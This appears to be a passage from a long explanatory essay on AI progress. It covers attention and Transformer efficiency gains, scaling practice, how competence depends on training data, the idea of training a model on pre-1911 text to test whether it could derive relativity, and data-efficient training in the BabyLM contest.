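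With attention, each token can draw on every earlier token directly. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what information the token needs, the key what information it has to offer, and the value the information itself. To process a token, the model compares its query with the key of each token it can draw on. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, which keeps long lists from producing enormous scores. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values:

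weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

output = sum over all the tokens of (weight × value)

Suppose a model has to choose between "was" and "were" after "The dog that chased the cats". The correct verb depends on the subject, "dog", although "cats" is closer. Say the scores are 3 for "dog" and 1 each for "chased" and "cats", and ignore the other words. Since e^3 is about 20.1 and e^1 about 2.7, "dog" gets a weight of 20.1/25.5, or 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each. The same scores would give the same weights if "dog" were 400 words away. The model computes the scores using parameters it learns in training.

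Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and built a translation model, the Transformer, from attention and simple layers that process each token separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so they added a signal for each token's position. Attention connects any two positions in one step. During training, the whole text is known in advance, so the model can process all positions at once, but the trained model still has to write one token at a time.

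The main disadvantage of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly mattered for translating single sentences. For a sentence of 50 tokens, with 512 numbers representing each token, an attention layer does only about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer.

The smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two models scored 27.3 on a standard English-to-German translation test after about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute. On English to French, the smaller model did worse than the recurrent system, 38.1 against 39.9, but the larger one scored 41.8 with about a sixth of the recurrent system's compute.

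These impressive results came from combining several ideas. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers first used attention as an addition to recurrent models. The Transformer also relied on residual shortcuts, layer normalization (which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range), and Adam, a recent optimizer at the time. It is a good example of what Hanson told AI Impacts, that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work.

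### What each change saves

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each improvement contributed. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | Older part | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each layer | Normalizing them after it | 1.87× |
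| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position signal | The 2017 position signal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a formula inside the simple layers | GeLU, an earlier formula | 1.17× |
| Simplified normalization | Standard normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05× |

Each of these saves less than a factor of two, and together they save less than the product of their individual savings. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back at once, the modern version saved only a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the individual savings. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part at a time can therefore make each part look more important than it was.

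The compute saved by switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, which even small models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. But the Transformer with older parts improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one, so the saving from the newer parts stayed about the same at every size.

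### How a gain can grow without a new idea

A little algebra shows how one idea can save more and more. Suppose that after C FLOP of training, the avoidable loss is a × C^(−p) with the old method and b × C^(−q) with the new one. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. If the new method needs only C′ FLOP to match the old method at C, then

b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p).

The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's. Solving for C′ gives

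gain = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

If p and q are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. With the invented values p = 0.04 and q = 0.05, the exponent is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, so a 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2, or 10. A new method that reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10^18 FLOP would reduce it by a factor of 30 at 10^23 FLOP, even if nobody had improved the method.

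Gundlach and colleagues' fits give an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the older model used for comparison. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year if each year's models were compared with an LSTM, even if the design of the newer models never changed. The same models would show no yearly improvement if they were compared with an earlier Transformer. The steady halving of compute needs that Ho and colleagues estimated is thus compatible with a single large idea combined with much more hardware.

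### The correction to scaling practice

The other large gain came from changing how developers divided their compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their formula gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues advised using about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens for the same run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the change makes little difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

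That factor is probably too high. The calculation uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and the corrected ones give a factor of about 2.4. Developers also didn't follow the 2020 formula exactly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly three times as many as the formula suggests for its budget.

Whether this gain counts as algorithmic progress is also debatable. In the example above, the better rule trains a smaller model on five times as much text. Finding the rule took research on training methods, but following it meant giving models more to learn from.

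### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined the savings. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correction to scaling practice | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
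| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The switch to Transformers and the scaling correction thus make up 88% of the total, but the total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with close to 90% from improvements that grow with scale. In the latest version, changing the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every case they tried, so their share is more reliable than the total.

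Even so, the share comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times that. The LSTM was also a plain one-layer design of a kind available in 2012. Its training propagated errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from up to 128 at once. Researchers have spent years working out how to train large Transformers and have done far less work on training LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might well narrow the gap.

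Counting FLOPs has the opposite bias, because it leaves out one of the Transformer's main advantages, its fuller use of the chip. An LSTM has to process a sequence one step at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle, so a comparison of training time or cost would probably favour the Transformer by more.

The mixture-of-experts model may be a third large idea. It passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it can have far more parameters without using them all at every step. Gundlach and colleagues credit this with a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20, and the research behind both found that the gain grows with compute. These estimates differ too much to establish how large the gain is. If it were a factor of 7, the other two ideas' share of progress would fall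 to about 77%, but the three ideas together would still account for most of it.

### What this means for Hanson and Yudkowsky

These results support Yudkowsky's belief that a few ideas can matter enormously. The Transformer is also a nearly ideal example of the kind of innovation that Hanson said could change his mind. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the Transformer saved far more compute than all the smaller changes they tested combined.

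But the Transformer's advantage came gradually, which fits Hanson's view better. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress together might come to a factor of only 20 at 10^16 FLOP. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would give a factor of 32 in a decade. A laboratory that had secretly invented the Transformer in 2012 would have had a useful lead with the computers of the time, but far less than a factor of 352, and would have needed years of growth in computing to get the rest. In reality, Google published the design, so everyone with enough chips benefited.

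Two such ideas in about a decade is very few, given how many people were looking for them, and one of the two mainly corrected advice that was two years old. This record gives little support to the theory that AI will take off through a rapid series of deep insights, though two cases are too few to predict how often such ideas will appear. The advances were lumpier than Hanson expected, but the progress they produced was fairly gradual because it depended on compute.

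### Whether another architecture would have served

The Transformer would matter less as a discovery if other designs could have done the same job, and recent work suggests they could. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested an LSTM redesigned for parallel training. They trained 672 models, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At every compute budget they compared, the new LSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer.

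In their results, models of the same size had about the same loss whichever design they used, when each was trained with the best amount of compute. The new LSTM did better mainly because it needs less arithmetic per token, so the same compute budget allows a larger model. This advantage depends on the length of the texts, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments, long enough for attention to require a lot of computation. Some of the researchers also work at NXAI, a company that develops the design. Still, these experiments were far larger than Gundlach and colleagues', and they make it unlikely that recurrence itself was the problem. The older LSTM's inability to train in parallel probably limited it more.

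The two designs also have different strengths. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) explains that attention is good at retrieving earlier text, such as an unusual name, whereas recurrent layers are better at tracking a changing situation, such as which of three cups hides a ball after several swaps. This is a reason to combine them, and in one comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, a hybrid with a few attention layers beat both pure designs.

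*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a careful test of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model is largely comparable to an existing Transformer, Olmo 3, but has recurrent layers in place of some of the attention layers. The hybrid did better on standard tests, and Ai2 (2026), the institute that built it, reports that it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge with 49% fewer tokens. That saving is larger than the one from any single part in Gundlach and colleagues' table. The recurrent layers Ai2 chose can also train in parallel. According to *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, versions of Qwen, Kimi, Granite and Nemotron also mix the two kinds of layer.

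This doesn't prove that researchers would have managed without the Transformer, because the newer recurrent designs came years later and borrow a lot from it, including the alternation of layers that mix information between tokens with layers that treat each token separately. But researchers would probably have found a comparable design before long. Forethought argues that as compute grows, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. The same reasoning applies to other designs that train in parallel, so growth in compute may have made it likely that someone would discover a design of this kind.

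## How closely a model's competence follows its training data

Transformers and redesigned LSTMs of the same size reach about the same loss when they train on the same text, so a model's abilities may depend more on its training text than on its design. If so, a model should be good only at what its training data cover well. This is easiest to test with facts, because a program can count the documents that mention each one.

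### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) compares a model's accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For a question about the city where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model whose training text is public, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

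Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with words. A model's accuracy on a concept, such as a species of bird, rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training examples of that concept grew tenfold. Going from 100,000 examples to a million therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, but this shows only that these questions are no harder to answer from a text.

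A second experiment is more convincing. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch. The new model did much worse on questions that many of the deleted documents had covered, but only slightly worse on questions that few had covered, because the first model had rarely known those answers either. This is good evidence that the documents gave the model its knowledge.

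No learner could deduce Dante's birthplace, so a model has to read it somewhere, but it is surprising that ten documents are usually not enough. The program's count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because when Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents may therefore give the answer about three times. Many people would still remember a birthplace after reading it three times, so the model's failure on such questions is a weakness in how it learns, even though more text would also fix it.

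Larger models do better on rare facts, but the improvement is slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. That number isn't a reliable estimate, because the trend comes from a single family of models and doesn't account for better text or a better training method.

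Collecting more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that they mostly cover the same facts well and the same ones badly. The rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that models still fail on rare knowledge, although scaling has improved their average performance. This effect is hard to measure in the leading models because their developers rarely disclose the training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned knowledge, but had to use a public collection of text to estimate how often each fact appeared in the models' training data, which may differ from that collection.

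### How rare facts produce a power law

In a long English text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a pattern called Zipf's law. Badhe and colleagues describe the knowledge in web text as similarly uneven, with most of it appearing only rarely. A simple example shows how this unevenness could produce the smooth, diminishing returns of a scaling law.

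Suppose the most common fact appears n times in a text, and the fact at rank r appears n/r^1.5 times. This falls off faster than Zipf's law for words, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A model learns a fact once it has seen it k times, so it learns every fact down to rank

R = (n/k)^(2/3).

If n is 10,000 and k is 10, the fact at rank 100 appears exactly ten times and the model learns the first 100 facts. The table shows what happens as the text grows. The last column assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it.

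| Amount of text | Sightings of the most common fact | Facts learned | Questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10,000 | 100 | 7.6% |
| 10× | 100,000 | 464 | 3.6% |
| 100× | 1 million | 2,154 | 1.6% |
| 1,000× | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Each tenfold increase in text cuts the share of missed questions by slightly more than half. That share is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −1/3, a power law like the penalty for limited text in the scaling law for loss. The curve is smooth even though the model learns each fact all at once. Real models have no fixed threshold, as BLOOM's gradual improvement shows, but the slope stays about the same if the threshold k varies from fact to fact, as long as k doesn't depend on how common the fact is.

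If a fact's frequency falls with its rank r as 1/r^a, the missed share is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −(a − 1)/a. The corrected scaling law has an exponent of about 0.37 for text, which would require a to be about 1.58. That is close to the example's 1.5, but that value is invented and loss depends on much more than facts, so the match isn't evidence that real scaling laws arise this way.

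In this example, a better learning algorithm can substitute for more text, up to a point. The number of facts learned depends only on n/k, so a model that needs one sighting instead of ten gains as much as it would from ten times the text. But k can't fall below one, so a model that remembers everything it reads once can learn more facts only from more text.

The example also shows how tests made up mostly of common questions can make a model seem much more knowledgeable than it is. Trained on the smallest amount of text, the model answers 92% of questions but has learned only 100 of the first 10,000 facts, or 1%. A specialist whose work depends equally on all 10,000 would find it nearly useless.

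### Looking up rare facts

A model doesn't have to remember a fact that it can look up. Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer to each question. This greatly raised accuracy, especially for rare facts, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also did. The researchers also tried an ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs, not always the right ones. With this search, the models no longer did badly on rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding those facts.

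Access to a search engine weakens the claim that an AI system needs many examples of every fact, because one accessible document may be enough. Search helps less when the model doesn't know there is anything to look up. A doctor who has never heard that two drugs interact badly may not think to check. Reading a page is also a poor substitute for practice in many skills, such as diagnosing an engine from its sound.

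Rare facts may be useful in training even if a model can't recall them reliably. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that facts occurring exactly once in the training data were correlated with more scientific discovery. The rare facts may not be the cause, but a developer who discards unusual documents because they barely improve the average score might lose something valuable.

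### Arithmetic and ciphers

Skills should depend less than facts do on what the training data covers, because one rule can handle cases the learner has never seen. Anyone who knows how to multiply can work out 23 × 18 without having seen the answer.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, does arithmetic more accurately with numbers that appear more often in its training data. They gave it two worked examples and asked it to multiply a number below 100 by a number up to 50. It got 36% right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers in the test appeared millions of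 times in the training text, which was often enough for the model to learn to recognize them.

Part of the gap is probably due to difficulty. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so a person would also do better with 10 than with 87. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they did nothing equivalent to deleting the documents and retraining the model.

One of the easiest tasks was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With two worked examples, GPT-J got 77% right and did 39 points better on the most frequent numbers. With eight, it got nearly everything right and the gap disappeared. On converting years to months, it got only 45% right with eight examples, and the gap was 55 points. This suggests that frequency matters most when a model has only partly learned a rule, and that a model that has fully learned a rule can apply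 it to rare cases as well as common ones, which isn't possible with arbitrary facts because they follow no rule.

McCoy and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in a much stronger model. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 apparently relied partly on what text usually looks like. They later tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall but still performed better when the answer was likely.

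Better training thus reduced the dependence on training data but did not remove it. A model that can run code can avoid it entirely when multiplying numbers or decoding messages, because a short program handles rare inputs as reliably as common ones. AI systems have also proved theorems that were not in any training data, so they can go beyond the answers in their data. But they may still depend on how well the data cover the methods they use.

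### Tests that resemble the training text

Coverage can also affect scores in a simpler way, through the words in a test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, a paper also known as *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, measured how well a text collection's vocabulary matches a benchmark's. Their measure is

mismatch = − sum over the benchmark's words of (share in the benchmark × log2 of share in the collection).

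If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a collection, each use of it in the benchmark counts for about 10 bits. If it makes up only one in 4,000, each use counts for about 12. The mismatch is the average number of bits per word in the benchmark, so it is lower when the benchmark's common words are also common in the collection. This measure ignores word order and meaning.

Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four text collections. On all ten benchmarks in their main comparison, collections with a lower mismatch produced higher scores. Nearly all of the benchmarks' words appeared in every collection, so the differences came from how often the words appeared. A collection of educational web pages did best on school science, but an older and supposedly worse collection beat it on a test of physical common sense. The text that developers call high-quality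 may therefore partly be text that resembles their tests.

The four collections differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also selected documents within a single collection. They kept the 20% of the educational collection that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on either the selected text or an equal amount of randomly chosen text. The selected text raised the average score on the seven tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other tests, the average rose only from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs.

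Copied test questions probably don't explain these results. Kim and colleagues checked twelve benchmarks, and in nine of them fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared a run of 13 words with the sampled documents. Removing the matching questions hardly changed the benefit of selecting text.

These results strengthen the suspicion that the twelvefold gain from newer text in the Patel-site experiment came partly because that text more closely matched the experiment's tests. But vocabulary can't fully explain what models learn. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the vocabulary mismatch didn't predict which collection was best for grammar, arithmetic or tests in languages other than English. Kim and colleagues also mostly studied models straight after pretraining, and scored them by which answer the models assigned the highest probability. A model that reasons through a problem before answering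 may depend much less on familiar wording.

### Whether a model from 1911 could discover relativity

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether a model can go beyond its training data. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

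Today's models can't take this test because their training data covers relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that such knowledge can easily look like insight. It gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of fast-moving bodies, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were included, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, when arbitrary labels replaced them.

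Relativity was the exception, and the model still got it right every time because it recognized the formula whatever the symbols were called. The experiment covered only five cases, two of them invented, with twelve attempts at each, but it shows why hiding the name of a famous discovery isn't enough.

Researchers have therefore begun training models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the pre-1900 model that once came close to the idea of the photon. According to 张, Hla's clues included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, an important step towards general relativity, but the model often imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

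In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of older text. They report that it understands language reasonably well. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at its cutoff, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can produce new physics.

The most informative comparison so far is between talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" they trained on recent web pages with the same design and amount of compute. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and simple numerical tasks. Unlike knowledge, some general skills thus seem to depend little on when the training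 text was written.

Programming falls in between. Talkie's training data contained no computer code, except any that slipped past the filters, and the only correct Python programs it wrote were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples it was given. Levine and colleagues gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some understanding of how to reverse an operation. But models trained on the web, which includes code, did far better, and the older models improved only slowly as their training compute grew.

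These models are also held back by the software that converts scans of old books and newspapers to text, which makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on this software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A historical model's failure may therefore reflect transcription errors as much as its learning algorithm.

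There is also too little old text to train a model close to the size of today's best. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs use thousands of times as much compute. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to find relativity, a larger one with the same algorithm might still succeed. But Einstein found it after reading much less, so a failure would still show that current methods learn less from old text than he did.

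A success on Hassabis's test would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can enter the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. A single page about curved spacetime could invalidate the result. Despite its filters, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the postwar division of Germany.

Even a perfectly enforced cutoff of 1911 would give the model a lot of help. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he published the central idea behind the elevator thought experiment, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Riemann's geometry was also available by then. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not make the leap to the premises. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read about part of that leap, so a cutoff before 1905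 would better test whether it could make one.

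## How little data a good learner needs

A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 years to get through talkie's 260 billion tokens. By the age of 13, children have mastered their native language after hearing fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024). *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million over 13 years.

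Frontier models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. A word is about 1.3 tokens in the experiments of Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, which gives this rough comparison:

| Learner | Words | Multiple of a 13-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| A 13-year-old | 100 million | 1 |
| Talkie | 200 billion | 2,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.1 trillion | 11,000 |
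| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 |
| A model with 30 trillion tokens | 23 trillion | 230,000 |

Hu and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, which is a little high, because a factor of a million would take 100 trillion words.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Children take in sights as well as words. If the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second, a common rough estimate, a child awake 14 hours a day receives about 240 terabytes by age 13. Thirty trillion tokens of text take up about 120 terabytes, so by that count the child has received more data than the model. But most of what the child sees is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Sight also can't be essential for learning a language. Hu and colleagues point out that blind children learn to speak largely without difficulty, although other research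 links sight to faster learning.

Children also start with whatever evolution built into them. At six characters a word, 100 million words are about 600 megabytes, slightly less than the 775 megabytes of the human genome. The genome has to describe a whole body, and nobody knows how much of it helps with language. Still, a model starts from random weights, so part of its training may replace what a child inherits. The data needed for that part would matter less than it seems, because a developer can do it once and then copy the weights.

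The comparison is also unfair to models because they learn much more than a child does. No 13-year-old can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law. A person would need about 175,000 years to read a 30-trillion-token collection, so some of the extra text goes toward breadth and doesn't reflect poor learning. One way to separate the effects of breadth and poor learning is to train a model on as little text as a child gets and see what it can do.

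### Models that read as little as a child

BabyLM, a contest that academic researchers have run every year since 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train a model. The limit is 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. The organizers supply a collection of speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can now use other text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. With repeats counted, a model may train on at most 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes through the text. A larger model may act as a teacher, but every word it generates for the student counts towards the limit. The rules don't limit compute directly.

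One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The dogs are asleep" and "The dogs is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares the 2023 entries with Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. ELC-BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, won both tracks.

| Model | Text | Grammar pairs | Language understanding | Preference for grammatical rules | Overall |
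|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organizers' best model, Strict | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The overall score also includes more sentence pairs. ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 overall only because of the "preference" test, which checks whether a model generalizes from grammar or from something superficial, such as whether a sentence contains "the". The understanding scores aren't quite comparable either. Entrants trained their models further on labelled examples of each task, while Llama 2 relied on examples in its prompt. Without that extra training, the organizers' own small models did no better than guessing. The organizers also dropped test questions containing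 words that were rare in the 10-million-word collection.

So the result shows that a hundred million words are enough to learn most of English grammar, but not that they can replace two trillion. The best 2023 entry scored only about three percentage points below people on the grammar pairs. A similar amount of text seems to work in French. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French-only model, trained within the 100-million-word limit, that chose the right sentence 86% of the time on a test of Quebec French.

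The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Scores that year rose strongly with training compute, partly because entrants could repeat their text as often as they liked. The organizers then introduced the limit on repeats, since no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the link between compute and scores then largely disappeared in the two text-only tracks. Progress also became harder. The winner on language tasks in the Strict track scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organizers had retrained under the new rules.

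Pictures and conversation haven't helped so far. No entry trained on images with captions beat the organizers' own models in 2024 or 2025, and no entry that learned from a teacher's feedback beat the best text-only ones. In 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged both tracks into the text tracks. These results are weak evidence that sight and interaction contribute little to human learning, because few teams tried these approaches, captioned photographs are very unlike what a child sees, and the organizers think the form in which they supplied images may have held the models back.

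Small models fall furthest behind on skills other than grammar. On a test of elementary world knowledge in 2025, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also describe research in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. These models also can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, and Sutskever's eager student would need something like this ability most of all. The mechanism for it seems to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the Strict track allows about 1.3 billion, even counting repeats.

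In 2026 an AI system took the lead in the Strict-Small track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's Qiushi Engine read the literature, designed experiments and trained models by itself. On 8 September its best model led the public leaderboard with a score of 42.25, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. One of its methods was to hide more of the nearby words that make a missing word easy to guess. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often guess a missing word from its neighbours without having followed the move. Hiding the neighbours forces the model to use earlier parts of the story.

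That method and others raised the score by only 0.23 over the system's previous model. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compared scored 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%. They got 67% to 73% of the grammar pairs right, less than ELC-BERT's 80% with 10 million words in 2023. The organizers have rewritten the testing software since then, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the limit on repeats probably explains some of the drop.

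### Using compute to make up for data

Repeating text is the simplest way to get more from it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes through a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes add less and less. Their formula assumed that extra passes never make the model worse. Kim and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's team had left out most of the runs in which it did get worse.

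Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text, penalizing large weights more heavily than the standard recipe does. Their best single model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. They gained more by ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions.

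A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose two models each give the correct next word, "tea", a probability of 0.6. One gives "coffee" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1, and the other gives "coffee" 0.1 and "milk" 0.3. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. "Tea" then gets 0.63 and the other two get 0.18 each. The models agree about the right word but make different mistakes, so the mistakes partly cancel and the loss on this word falls from 0.51 to 0.46.

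Using an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text would. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the gain would reach 5.17 times with infinitely many, infinitely large models. They also tested text collections of up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect a similar gain with larger collections. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so they trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

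These gains take far more compute. If each of the five models trains on the text 16 times, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles suggests, training takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer using the same text at 20 tokens per parameter would train a model of 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The ensemble therefore uses roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest that reverses the NanoGPT speedrun by fixing the training text at 100 million tokens and leaving compute unlimited. Within a few weeks, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Q Labs thinks ensembling is probably the most understudied way to scale up pretraining.

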